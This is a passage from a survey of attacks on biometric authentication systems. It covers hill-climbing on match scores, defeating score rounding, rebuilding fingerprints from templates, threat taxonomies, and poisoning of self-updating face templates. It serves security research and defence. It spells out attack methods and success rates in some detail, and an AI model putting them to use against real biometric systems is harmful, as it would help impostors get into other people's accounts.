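In *Attacks on biometric systems*, Uludag and Jain (2004) adapted hill climbing to fingerprints. Their program attacked at point 4, sending invented lists of minutiae directly to the matcher. The attacker had to see the scores and know the data format, as well as the size and resolution of the sensor's images, which manufacturers generally publish. The attacker did not know the victim's template or the threshold.

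The program began with 100 random lists of 25 minutiae each and kept the one with the highest score. It then moved, added, replaced or deleted one minutia at a time. The test system had 160 accounts and a threshold of 12.22 on a scale from 0 to 100, which gave a FAR of 0.1% and a GAR of 87.6%. The 2004 version needed an average of 271 attempts per account. Uludag later improved it by using statistics on where minutiae tend to occur in each of the main types of fingerprint, such as loops and whorls. This version broke into all 160 accounts in 107 to 531 attempts, with an average of 182. The first 100 attempts were always the initial guesses, so the average account needed about 80 more.

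In one account, the best initial guess scored 5.6. The score rose to 8.6 by attempt 150 and 10.5 by attempt 175, and at attempt 192 the matcher accepted a list of minutiae that scored 13.3. That list had ten minutiae, five of which matched the victim's 16. Across all the accounts, the successful lists averaged 6.8 matching minutiae, about half the 13.5 of genuine users. The attack therefore passed without reconstructing whole fingerprints. Uludag suggests that a matcher could require more matching minutiae, but this would reject more genuine users, some of whom also passed with only five.

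Uludag compares the 182 attempts with the 1,000 that a FAR of 0.1% implies for an attacker who submits random lists without seeing the scores. The comparison understates the advantage of hill climbing. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues note in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems* (2006) that the FAR comes from comparisons of real fingerprints, which match more often than random lists do.

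They tried the Uludag and Jain method on two other matchers, NIST's reference software running on a computer and a prototype smart card that stored the template and did the comparison internally. They attacked 150 templates, from two fingers of each of 75 people, and counted an attack as a success if it took fewer attempts than guessing with real fingerprints would need on average. On the NIST matcher, the original method succeeded against only two of the 150. They improved it by placing minutiae only in the area where most real ones occur and by using only the two most productive kinds of change, adding and replacing minutiae. The table gives the results with the best settings for each matcher.

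| | NIST reference matcher | Smart-card matcher |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.10% | About 0.16% |
| Rightful users rejected | 3.33% | 17.33% |
| Average attempts needed with real fingerprints | 1,000 | 640 |
| Accounts broken within that number | 40 of 150 | 123 of 150 |
| Accounts broken with more attempts | 143 of 150 | 146 of 150 |

The limit in the last row was 5,000 attempts for the NIST matcher. For the card, the paper gives the limit as 2,000 in the text and 5,000 in a table.

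These results show that the success of hill climbing depends heavily on the matcher. If all accounts are equally vulnerable, an attacker who submits real fingerprints up to the average number needed will break about 63% of the accounts, or 95 of 150. Hill climbing did better than that against the card and much worse against the NIST matcher. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues add that hill climbing has the advantage of not requiring a collection of more than a thousand real fingerprints.

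The smart card did not protect its users in this test, even though it stored the template and ran the matcher internally. The attackers knew the template format, so they could send lists of minutiae through an ordinary card reader and receive a score from 0 to 100 for each list, without opening the card or reading its memory.

Galbally, McCool and Marcel (2009) improved the method further in an attack on an eigenface system. They started from statistics on a group of other users and adapted those statistics to each victim using the scores. They broke into more than 85% of the accounts they attacked.

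### Rounding and masking the scores

The obvious defense is to make the scores less informative. Soutar and colleagues had suggested rounding them, and the BioAPI Consortium, an industry group, adopted the idea in its 2001 specification of a standard interface for biometric software. In the example with three numbers, suppose the matcher rounds each score down to a multiple of five. The first two attempts score 13 and 14, but the attacker sees 10 both times and cannot tell that the change helped. According to the specification, which Adler (2004) quotes in workshop slides, returning scores only in steps "eliminates this method of attack."

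Adler's *Images Can Be Regenerated From Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (2004) describes a way around the rounding of match scores. Suppose that an image's true score is 6.4 and the system rounds down to a whole number, so the attacker sees 6. An improvement of 0.1 would be invisible. The attacker therefore first adds random noise to one quarter of the image until the displayed score just drops to 5. The true score is now slightly below 6, perhaps 5.95. If a change to the opposite quarter adds 0.1, the true score rises to 6.05 and the display returns to 6. The attacker now knows that the change helped, keeps it, and removes the noise.

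Adler tested this on a commercial face recognition program, using five target images and three levels of rounding. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on an ordinary computer of the time. He measured success as the probability that a given score came from two images of the same person. For a representative target, this probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, 0.997 with moderate rounding and 0.978 with the coarsest.

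Rounding therefore weakened the attack by more than these probabilities suggest. Adler acknowledged that the image from the coarsest setting would not have passed a system with a FAR of 1%, but he expected a longer run or a better algorithm to improve the image. Coarse rounding also makes scores less useful for legitimate purposes, such as combining the results of a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher.

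Uludag tried a stronger defense, which he calls masking. Whenever the matcher rejected an input, it returned a random number below the threshold instead of the true score. The decisions stayed the same, but the attacker could no longer tell whether a change had helped. Averaging the results of repeated submissions would not help either, because the random numbers did not depend on the true score. With masking, the program broke into none of the 160 accounts within 1,200 attempts each. However, a system that receives only masked scores can no longer combine the scores of several matchers.

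A limit on failed attempts also slows the attack, but the attacker can continue the next day. Uludag calculates that an attack of 200 attempts would take ten days on a system that allows 20 failures a day. Under the same limit, Adler's attack on rounded scores would take more than 18 years, since it needs 135,000 comparisons.

### Fingerprints rebuilt from templates

An attacker who obtains the template does not need scores. In the early 2000s, many companies that sold biometric systems claimed that the template would reveal little to such an attacker. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) quotes a typical claim about fingerprint payment systems: "it is not possible to recreate the fingerprint from the stored template." Adler lists the usual arguments, which were that a template records selected features rather than the image, often from only a small part of it, that it takes up only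 a few hundred bytes, and that its format is secret. For these reasons, companies compared templates to password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that are hard to reverse.

In 2001, Christopher Hill, a student at the Australian National University, worked out the format of one company's fingerprint templates and generated images that its matcher accepted. His method required the locations of certain landmarks in the ridge pattern, such as the center of a loop. *From Template to Image* (Ross, Shah and Jain, 2007) showed that the position and direction of each minutia were enough to reconstruct part of the fingerprint.

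The method relies on ridges changing direction smoothly. Each minutia's recorded direction follows the ridge it lies on, so three neighboring minutiae indicate how the ridges run in the triangle between them. The program estimates the direction at each point inside the triangle as a weighted average of the three, with the nearest minutia counting most. Combining many triangles produces a map of ridge directions for much of the finger. The program then draws lines that follow the map, ends some of them at the recorded minutiae, and thickens them to resemble ridges.

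The minutiae alone were also enough for a classifier to sort prints into four general types with 84% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. An attacker can use a print's type to reduce the number of attempts, as Uludag's program did.

Ross and colleagues tested the reconstructed images by using a commercial matcher to compare them with 2,000 original prints. The matcher ranked the correct original first in about 23% of cases, compared with 0.05% expected from random guessing. Even a top-ranked original may score below the threshold for acceptance, so the 23% does not measure the probability that the system accepted the image, although Uludag describes it that way. The test was relatively easy because each image only had to match the impression its minutiae came from, not a new impression of the same finger.

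Stronger evidence soon followed that an attacker could get in with a stolen template. In *Fingerprint Image Reconstruction from Standard Templates*, Cappelli, Lumini and colleagues (2007) reconstructed fingerprint images from templates and tested them on nine recognition algorithms. They concluded that the images were unlikely to deceive a human expert but had a high chance of deceiving commercial systems. In *An Evaluation of Direct Attacks Using Fake Fingers Generated from ISO Templates* (2010), members of the same group made physical fake fingers from templates in the international standard format. At a high-security threshold, the matcher they tested accepted the fake fingers in more than 75% of attempts.

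An image only needs minutiae in the right places to pass a minutiae matcher, and the template lists those places. The arguments that templates were safe had assumed that an attacker would need to recover the whole image. Keeping the format secret could not help once systems began to exchange templates in a published standard. The 2010 experiment also connects two points on the IBM list, because someone who copies a template from the database at point 6 can use it to attack the sensor at point 1, possibly in a different organization's system.

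### What the attacker can observe

Hill climbing does not fit neatly into a list of attack locations. Adler submitted images, which corresponds to point 2, and Uludag and Jain submitted minutiae at point 4, but both attacks also depended on information from the point where the matcher sends its result to the application. The IBM list includes that location as point 8, but only for attacks that change the result, not those that read it. Bolle and colleagues briefly mentioned hill climbing in 2002, also outside their numbered list.

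In Uludag's masking experiment, the attacker submitted the same kind of data at the same point with and without masking, and the matcher had the same threshold and therefore the same FAR. A diagram of attack points would be identical for both systems, yet the attacker broke into all the accounts without masking and none with it. To distinguish the two systems, an analyst has to record what the attacker learns from each attempt, as well as where the attacker can interfere. The number of attempts also matters, because a weak signal can be enough if the attacker can collect it thousands of times.

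Hiding the score may not be enough if the attacker can calculate a substitute. Adler demonstrated this in *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, on a system designed to have no ordinary match score. Biometric encryption combines a secret code with a person's biometric data, so that only a new sample from that person should release the code. To allow for differences between samples, the system stores each bit of the code in several places and takes a majority vote. Adler noticed that the copies of each bit agree more often as the submitted image gets closer to the right one, and he used the amount of agreement as a score.

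Adler's test used a simplified version for face recognition, with a 20-bit code and each bit stored in five places. Hill climbing produced an image that gave the correct value in 96% of the places, easily enough to release the code. Other genuine photographs of the enrolled person typically reached only 82% to 86%. The attacker needed the stored template and a copy of the software, which Adler considered realistic when templates are stored on identity documents.

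## Longer lists and other ways to organize the threats, 2002 to 2018

While some researchers tested attacks at the IBM points, others revised the diagram. The eight points did not cover the staff who run a biometric system or the computers it runs on, and the first revisions filled such gaps by adding more points. By 2005 one list had 20 points. In 2006 Roberts argued that the lists had become too complicated for their intended users, and several researchers tried organizing the threats by something other than location.

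### From five subsystems to twenty attack points

One of the diagrams on which the longer lists are based came from work on measuring error rates. J. L. Wayman divided a biometric system into five subsystems: data collection, transmission, signal processing, storage and decision. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) shows the parts of each. Data collection includes the sensor and the user's presentation of the trait. Transmission compresses the sample, sends it and expands it again. Signal processing finds the fingerprint or face in the image, extracts its features, checks their quality and compares them with a template. The decision subsystem then applies the threshold and the rules for acceptance.

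Mansfield and Wayman exclude vulnerability and security from their guide, although they call the kinds of testing they leave out "possibly more important". Their diagram still helped people who studied attacks, because it separated steps that the IBM researchers had merged or omitted. One such step is the quality check, which normally rejects smudged or badly lit samples. An attacker who can deceive it may be able to enroll a poor image or have a good one rejected.

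In 2005 Bartlow and Cukic, of West Virginia University, combined Wayman's subsystems with the IBM list. They added administrative supervision, the IT environment (such as the operating system and database software) and the presentation of a token, for example a smart card. Roberts counts 20 attack points and 22 vulnerabilities in the result. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System*, a 2018 survey by Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey, describes each point. By their account, a dishonest administrator is involved at five of the 20 points: two at data collection, two at the final decision, and point 19 (false enrollment). Transmission accounts for another five. The IT environment has only one, although it includes all the other software on the machine.

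Joshi and colleagues consider the framework useful as a benchmark for testing defenses, but object that it offers no method for designing them.

Buhan, Bazen and colleagues extended the list in *A False Rejection Oriented Threat Model for the Design of Biometric Authentication Systems* because they were worried about systems rejecting legitimate users. They studied watch lists and "smart guns" that fire only for their owners. A smart gun that rejects a police officer during a struggle could get the officer killed, so they wanted a false reject rate below one in 10,000, the accepted failure rate for police weapons. They examined four official documents on biometric security and found 48 distinct threats, only three of which, including cutting the power, were specifically about false rejection. The IBM diagram had no power supply, so they added one, along with the audit log, cryptography, users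 and the physical environment, bringing the total to 17 attack points.

Adler also goes through a system module by module, using a diagram with ten steps. The first is the claim of identity, which he includes even though it is not biometric. A passport may be hard to forge, but officials often issue one based on a birth certificate from a local government, hospital or religious authority. An applicant with a false birth certificate can therefore obtain a real passport and enroll with it, even if the enrollment officer is honest.

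Two attacks in Adler's chapter start at enrollment and affect other users. Some systems lower their threshold when they hold many noisy samples, so an attacker who enrolls such samples can raise the false accept rate (FAR). Some matchers calculate one threshold for all users from the statistical differences between enrolled people, and an attacker could shift it with specially made samples. Machine learning researchers would call both attacks poisoning. Adler describes the first under denial of service and quality control, and the second under the matcher, where the damage occurs. An analyst who used the diagram to decide what to protect might therefore protect the matcher's code but overlook the enrollment process.

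### How finely to draw the diagram

Joshi and colleagues' own model shows how much the number of points depends on how the system is drawn. They give the number of vulnerable points as fifteen in their introduction, but their diagram and table have sixteen. They count the sensor twice, once for fraud and once for physical damage. They also count the channel from the decision module to the application twice, once for false matches and once for false non-matches. Those errors arise when features are compared and would occur even if the channel were secure. Without the duplicates, the model has fourteen locations.

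Most of the increase from eight to fourteen attack points comes from two new modules. Joshi and colleagues put a template protection module, which encrypts or distorts the features, between the feature extractor and the matcher. This adds the module itself, splits one channel into two, and creates another channel to the database. Separating the decision from the matcher adds a module and a channel, and the application is the sixth addition. The count depends partly on how the system is drawn, since an engineer who put all of these parts on one chip could reasonably draw them as a single box.

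The number of attack points also varies with what the system does. *Biometrics in identity management*, from the European identity research network FIDIS, lists nine sensitive points and notes that they differ between verification and identification. One of the nine, an error in transmitting the user's claim of identity, can happen only in verification.

A more detailed diagram can still reveal new attacks. A template protection module uses a secret key, which an attacker may be able to work out from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. These are side-channel attacks, which exploit physical traces of a computation. Joshi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Galbally and colleagues on NIST's reference fingerprint matcher, in which higher scores took longer to compute on average. A hill-climbing attacker could therefore use timing to recover some of the information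 that hiding the score was meant to withhold. This leak, however, is at the matcher, which was already on the IBM list, so the extra boxes weren't needed to find it.

### Starting from the attacker's goal

The main alternative to a list of attack locations is the attack tree, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and beneath it are the ways to achieve it. In Schneier's example, which Adler uses, the goal is to open a safe, and the ways include picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Each of these divides into further steps, so learning the combination might involve eavesdropping or bribery. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all be completed. Adler credits the first attack trees for biometric systems to Cukic and Bartlow, who also produced the longest of the location lists.

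*On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, by Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess, organizes attacks in a tree with the goal "Get falsely accepted". The tree's four main branches are using a fake finger, reactivating a print left on the sensor, finding someone whose finger happens to match, and using the victim's real finger. The paper rates the effort for several steps by adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. The hardest step determines the rating when an attacker must complete every step, and the easiest route determines it when any one of several will do.

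For a fake finger, lifting a usable print from a surface scored 14 points (moderate), making the fake from an image of the print scored 8 (basic), and defeating liveness detection scored 22 (high). The whole attack therefore rates high on a sensor with effective liveness detection and moderate on one without. Finding a look-alike scored between 14 and 20, depending on the FAR. At a FAR of 0.05%, an attacker would have to try to impersonate 5,990 people for a 95% chance of success.

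Unlike a list of locations, these figures show how much a defense at one point improves the whole system. Adding liveness detection raises the fake-finger branch from 14 points to 22, but an attacker can still look for a match, which is rated at 20 points or fewer, so the system gains less than the improvement at the sensor suggests. Henniger and colleagues give no rating for the other two branches, although they describe cutting off a victim's finger as "rather easy". They present their numbers as estimates that need more experiments and wider agreement.

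Buhan and colleagues thought that ordinary attack trees gave the analyst too little help, because the method explains how to connect the steps of an attack but not how to think of them. They complained that the usual advice was to think hard. Their alternative, the "3W tree", has fixed levels. The first is who the attacker is: an outsider, an insider or a well-funded organization. The second is how close the attacker gets, from being near the device to possessing it and being able to open it. The third is which of the 17 points the attacker interferes with, and the last is whether the result is a false acceptance or a false rejection.

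They combined four degrees of access with 17 attack points, which gave 68 threats, and judged 13 of them serious. For one combination, they asked whether someone in possession of a smart gun could break the connection between its feature extractor and matcher so that it would reject its owner. They recommended a tamper-evident seal on the handle so that the officer could see if someone had opened it. The official documents had also mentioned tampering but did not specify where in the device it might happen, so the list of locations was an essential part of this tree.

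Cukic later returned to the subject with Marasco, Shehab and Rauf in *Attack Trees for System Protection against Evolving Biometric Presentation Attacks* (2017). They say that trees do not adequately represent the attacker's motives, the risk of being caught or public knowledge of a flaw. Their examples come from border control. One woman paid a plastic surgeon to alter her fingerprints, and another got through a checkpoint with special tape over hers. At an airport, an attacker also has to stay calm in front of the officers supervising the scanner. To cover such factors, Marasco and colleagues supplement the tree with 42 cards that prompt analysts to discuss an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and the harm to people.

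### Sorting by cause

Jain and colleagues use a fishbone diagram, a chart on which possible causes branch off a line leading to a failure. One branch is intrinsic failure, meaning errors that occur without an attacker. They divide deliberate attacks by what makes them possible. Poor administration allows insiders to commit fraud or abuse the procedures for exceptional cases, such as people without usable fingerprints. Nonsecure infrastructure allows Trojan horses, replayed data and stolen templates. The third cause is "biometric overtness": people leave their fingerprints on surfaces and show their faces in public, so others can copy them.

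The cause often indicates who should respond. A better matcher may reduce intrinsic failure but will not stop a corrupt administrator. Jain and colleagues also distinguish two effects, intrusion and denial of service, and any of the four causes can lead to intrusion.

The boundaries between causes are debatable, as is the number of points on a list. Joshi and colleagues describe an earlier fishbone diagram with five causes, which separated insecure processing from infrastructure, and a later version that merged the two. Jain and colleagues put hill climbing under nonsecure infrastructure. In the 2006 smart-card experiment, however, the interface worked as designed, and the weakness was the designers' decision to return a detailed score.

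### Roberts's objection and a reply to it

Roberts wrote for security managers, who had to decide where to spend money. He thought that a single diagram could not represent everything relevant to an attack, and that trying to make it do so had produced models that were less and less useful in practice. He proposed analyzing three things separately and then combining the results: threat agents (the people), threat vectors (the points or routes they use) and system vulnerabilities (the flaws that let them succeed). *Risk Analysis of Biometric Systems* (Dimitriadis and Polemi, 2004) had already applied risk analysis to biometrics, compiling a set of vulnerabilities, risk factors and countermeasures for use with existing risk analysis tools.

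Considering people separately draws attention to insiders. Roberts cites a 2005 survey of computer crime in New Zealand, in which 60% of the organizations that had incidents reported some from outside and 70% reported some from inside. The survey covered computer systems in general, so it does not show how common insider attacks on biometric systems were.

Roberts describes attack vectors under 17 headings, more than twice the number on the IBM list. His diagram still follows the data from the sensor to the output. Some headings are locations, and others are techniques or outcomes. Denial of service, for example, is an outcome that can result from spilling liquid on a sensor or corrupting a template.

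A defender of location lists could reply that each point names a component or connection that someone can be made responsible for. The database manager can restrict who may write to the database, and the supplier of the feature extractor can sign its code so that the system detects changes. Joshi and colleagues' table pairs every point with countermeasures. Nobody can be made responsible in the same way for a motive such as greed, and a dozen parties may share responsibility for "nonsecure infrastructure". The smart-gun example supports this reply, because Buhan and colleagues got from the general threat of tampering to a specific recommendation only after asking where tampering could occur.

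The reply is weaker when responsibility depends on how a system is built. Roberts counts 20 combinations of places to store and compare templates, including central servers, local computers and cards. If the matcher is on a card, the card's owner carries it and the server manager cannot protect it. The list therefore has to be redrawn for each design. It also has to include the people who operate the components, whom the IBM list of 2001 left out.

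### A bribed administrator

Suppose an administrator accepts a bribe to enroll an outsider as an employee who does not exist. The outsider presents a real finger. Bolle and colleagues warned of this kind of collusion in 2002, because the system then treats the outsider as a genuine user. A performance test would also count the outsider's visits as genuine attempts, because the finger matches the enrolled template. The table shows where this incident belongs in each scheme.

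| Scheme | Place of the incident | What the scheme reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM list of 2001 | None; point 6, an altered template, is closest | Stored templates need protection | The administrator had permission to add the template |
| Bartlow and Cukic | Point 19, false enrollment | The same administrator could interfere at four other points | How difficult the fraud is |
| Joshi and colleagues | Point 1, the sensor, with other administrative fraud | Fraud can enter where the system collects samples | The defenses listed there do not address a real finger under a false name |
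| Buhan and colleagues | An insider at point 16, users | The remedy is a matter of operating procedures | Their detailed scenarios cover only outsiders |
| Henniger and colleagues | None | The effort an outsider would need without inside help | The tree covers impersonation of people already enrolled |
| Jain and colleagues | Administration, enrollment fraud | Better recognition would not help | Which component or record to inspect |
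| Roberts | An attacker, using false enrollment, through weak operations management | The person, the route and the weakness may need different remedies | A deliberate insider is in the same category as an outside attacker |

Roberts's categories fit the administrator awkwardly. His "authorised users" are people who compromise a system unintentionally, so a corrupt administrator has to count as an "attacker", although Roberts discusses collusion separately. Henniger and colleagues left the incident out on purpose. They wanted to compare fingerprints with passwords, so they considered only threats specific to biometrics and assumed that attackers could not read or alter stored templates. They add that evaluations of real systems should check such assumptions.

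Joshi and colleagues suggest the most specific remedy in their discussion of insider attacks, which is to divide enrollment among three departments. One issues an identity card, another checks the person's documents, and a third records the fingerprint on the card. The outsider would then need either accomplices in several departments or documents good enough to deceive the honest ones. An attack tree would represent the accomplices as steps that are all necessary. Under Henniger and colleagues' rule, however, the hardest step determines the rating, so bribing three equally corruptible officials would rate no higher than bribing one.

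## Biometric attacks reclassified as attacks on learning systems, 2006 to 2020

Everyone who drew up the lists, trees and fishbone diagrams began with a biometric system and looked for ways it could fail. In March 2006, five computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which sorted attacks without needing a diagram of a system. The paper was mainly about spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy later combined this approach with the IBM attack points, which led them to an attack on biometric systems that the location lists had missed.

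### Three axes, none of them a location

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence describes whether the attack affects training. A causative attack changes what the system learns by controlling some of its training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the trained system or analyzes it offline. Security violation describes the harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from a targeted attack on one particular case to an indiscriminate attack, in which any case serves the attacker's purpose.

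An attacker might train an intrusion detector to ignore one known exploit, which is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Another attacker might make the detector block so much legitimate traffic that the administrator switches it off, which is a causative availability attack.

None of the three properties is a place in the system. The table applies them to some biometric attacks.

| Attack | Point on the 2001 list | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
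|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelatin copy of one employee's finger | 1 | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| "Wolf" list of minutiae that matches many users | 4 | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Fake faces that draw one user's template toward the attacker's face | 1 | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Fake faces that spoil one user's template and lock the user out | 1 | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
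| Noisy enrollments that make the system lower its threshold for everyone | None | Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate |

Three of these attacks enter at the sensor, and liveness detection might stop all three, but they affect the system differently. A gelatin finger does no further harm once a guard confiscates it, whereas a corrupted template does harm until someone replaces it. The axes capture this difference, which is missing from the attack-point numbers. However, an engineer who knows only that an attack is causative and targeted still needs the point number to know which cable or database to protect.

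Barreno and colleagues also considered what an attacker can learn from a system's answers. Even a reply such as "Request denied" helps an attacker map what the system accepts, and someone who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. They suggested hiding information and adding randomness as defenses, but called this part of their work speculative. They warned especially about systems that continue to learn during use, because an attacker can influence how they change, and gradual attacks may be hard to detect. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues added a formal account of the interaction between attacker and defender.

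### The Cagliari framework

The Cagliari researchers turned the taxonomy into a procedure for testing a system before its release. The journal article *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) presents the procedure in general form, and its abstract begins with biometrics as an example of an application with adversaries. A shorter account, *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), had already appeared. By then the taxonomy had a third security violation, privacy, in which the attacker obtains confidential information from the system.

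The designer first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then calculates the best attack under those assumptions. The attacker chooses the feasible attack *a* that maximizes *g*(*a*; θ), where *g* measures success and θ is what the attacker knows. The designer usually starts by assuming the attacker has perfect knowledge, which gives the worst case, then repeats the calculation with more realistic limits.

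In Russu's biometric example, an attacker who knows nothing about the system and has only a print that the victim left on a surface does best by making a fake finger as similar to that print as possible. An attacker who also knows the matching algorithm can do better. A designer who has written down only "point 1, fake finger" will miss this difference.

Roli and colleagues limited the general framework to attacks that manipulate data, leaving out attacks on physical infrastructure such as sensors. To apply it to a biometric system, they had to specify where the manipulated data could enter, and they used the eight attack points to do this.

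### Eleven points and three kinds of attack

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues combined the two traditions in *Adversarial biometric recognition* (2015), a review in a special issue of *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. Russu, a co-author, sets out the same scheme in the third chapter of the thesis.

Their diagram has eleven attack points. Points 1 to 7 are those of the IBM list. Point 8 was the channel that carries the result to the application in the 2001 list, but here it belongs to the processing modules and represents the decision threshold. Point 9 is the fusion rule, which combines the scores from several templates or traits. Points 10 and 11 exist only in systems that update their own templates. Point 10 is the self-update threshold, which determines whether a new sample is similar enough to be used for an update, and point 11 is the update policy, which determines how the template changes.

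*Biometrics 101* added the enrollment center and the application, for a total of eleven attack points. The Cagliari diagram uses a different set of points. It has none for the enrollment center, but the scheme includes enrollment as a stage that an attacker may influence.

The framework uses the attack points to specify the attacker's capability, meaning where the attacker can interfere, and to list what the attacker may know: the type of sensor, which channels are insecure, how the feature extractor and matcher work, the thresholds, and some of the stored templates. Knowing templates is the biometric counterpart of knowing a classifier's training data. A hill-climbing attacker, for instance, can send data at point 2 or 4 and see the score, but does not know the templates at point 6. In Uludag's masking experiment, two systems had identical attack points, but only one was vulnerable. The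 Cagliari scheme can account for this because it distinguishes the two systems by what the attacker can learn.

Biggio and colleagues then sorted the known attacks by goal and influence into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. They classed impersonation with a fake trait or a replayed image as evasion, and their examples include Matsumoto's gelatin fingers. They classed hill climbing as a privacy attack because it recovers information about a template, usually to prepare for impersonating someone. The only examples they gave of poisoning were from two papers by their own group.

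The classification is not always consistent. One table in Russu's thesis places hill climbing in the channels at points 2 and 4, and another places it at the matcher. The word "evasion" also had an older meaning in biometrics. Evans, Marcel and colleagues use it in *Guest Editorial*, which introduced the special issue, for people who alter a trait to avoid being recognized, such as a wanted person in disguise. In the review, a few pages later, it means getting accepted as someone else. Both uses fit the machine learning sense, although the first attacker wants a low match score and the second wants a high one.

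Some attacks have little place among Russu's three kinds. Russu sets aside malicious software as a rare case when describing evasion, which leaves little room for an overridden feature extractor or matcher. The administrator who takes a bribe to enroll a nonexistent employee fits none of the three well. Poisoning covers templates that an attacker adds to a victim's record, but enrolling a nonexistent employee changes no victim's record. Russu mentions insiders as a special category outside the main scheme.

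### The charge against earlier biometric work

Adler's hill climbing and the wolf inputs of Une and colleagues both exploited weaknesses of pattern recognition algorithms, so Russu overstates in writing that all earlier studies of biometric security had disregarded such weaknesses. But Adler and Une's group had no common name for these weaknesses and no method for looking for more.

The charge is fairer if it concerns method. The fingerprint matchers of 2002 were mostly not trained on examples, and Matsumoto and colleagues made their gelatin fingers by copying real ones, not by calculating what shape would exploit the matchers. Calling this an evasion attack adds nothing to what the experiment found. The reclassification is useful only if it leads to attacks or defenses that the old description would not have suggested, and the review offers two examples.

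One example is a better fake face. Some systems store several photographs of each user and accept a new face if its average similarity to them is high enough. An attacker who has collected other photographs of the victim could print the best one. An attacker who also knows the matching algorithm can calculate the face with the highest average similarity to all the collected photographs. In Russu's illustration, three photographs scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56 against the victim's stored templates, and the calculated face scored 0.63. This single case, on a simple eigenface system, demonstrates the idea but does not measure how much such an attacker gains in general. The other example is the poisoning of templates.

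Biometrics researchers had tried to stop hill climbing by rounding or hiding the scores. In the review, Russu also warns that this might not protect privacy, since an attacker might need only the "accept" and "reject" decisions, which machine learning researchers had already used to reverse-engineer classifiers. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman demonstrated such an attack on face recognition in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026). They recovered templates almost exactly and used a generative model to turn them into detailed face images, which passed the system more than 98% of the time. The attacker must be able to inject enough templates, which corresponds to point 4.

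*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (October 2026) reports a way to reduce the number of queries by more than 80%, using a model that has already learned what faces look like. According to the paper, the attack works whatever method protects the templates, because any system has to reveal whether it accepted the user. Uludag's masking hid the scores but left the decisions visible, so it is a weaker defense than it appeared.

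### How a series of fakes moves a template

Faces age, and lighting and hairstyles change, so an enrollment template matches its owner less well over time. Template self-update corrects this by adding samples that the system accepts with high confidence. Designers make the update threshold strict because a mistake would add an impostor's face to someone's record. Roli (2012), in *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?*, discusses the common choice of a threshold at which the false accept rate (FAR) is zero in tests, and notes that self-update has proved effective for many biometrics.

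In the system that the Cagliari researchers attacked, the template x_c is the average of *n* images of the user, each converted into a list of numbers. When a new image x is close enough, the template moves a little toward it:

x_c′ = x_c + (x − x_c)/n, provided that the distance from x to x_c is at most d_c

The limit d_c rejects an impostor's face, but it applies to each image separately. A fake at exactly distance d_c passes and moves the template by d_c/*n*, so the next fake can lie slightly further from the original template. An attacker moves the template toward their own face fastest by placing every fake on the straight line between the two.

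In a simplified example, all faces lie on a single line, with the victim's template at 0 and the attacker's face at 10. With *n* = 5 and d_c = 5, the attacker starts at twice the permitted distance.

| Fake | Position of the fake | Template afterwards | Distance from the template to the attacker's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
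| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

After five fakes, the attacker's real face is within the update limit, so the attacker no longer needs fakes and can move the template further with their own face. The attacker may get in even sooner, because systems often accept users at a greater distance than they allow for an update. If this system accepts faces at a distance of up to 7, it admits the attacker after the third fake. The victim, at 0, still gets in after the fifth, but three visits by the attacker with their own face would move the template to 6, 6.8 and then 7.44, and the system would reject the victim.

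Barreno and colleagues had analyzed the same geometry in 2006, in a different application. Their detector treated data as normal if it fell within a sphere around the average of past data, and it retrained on whatever it accepted. The best attack was to place data where the line from the sphere's center to the attacker's goal crossed the sphere's edge. Kloft and Laskov developed the analysis for anomaly detectors in 2010. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a 2012 conference paper by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, brought it from machine learning to biometrics and cites the earlier work as the source of its results on the optimal attack.

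How many fakes the attacker needs depends on what happens to old samples. With a finite window, *n* stays the same and each fake moves the template equally far. With an infinite window, the system keeps every sample, so *n* grows and each fake has less effect than the last. If D is the distance between the two faces, the minimum number of fakes needed to replace the template completely is about

n × D/d_c with a finite window, and n × (e^(D/d_c) − 1) with an infinite one

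The 2012 paper prints the update threshold in these formulas where its geometry requires the distance d_c. The table gives the results for *n* = 10, rounded up.

| Distance between the faces | Finite window | Infinite window |
|---|---|---|
| d_c | 10 fakes | 18 fakes |
| 2 d_c | 20 fakes | 64 fakes |
| 3 d_c | 30 fakes | 191 fakes |

A system that discards old samples tracks its user's aging face more closely, but an attacker can also move its template more easily. Averaging over more images at the start slows poisoning whether the system discards old samples or keeps them.

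### The experiments of 2012 and 2013

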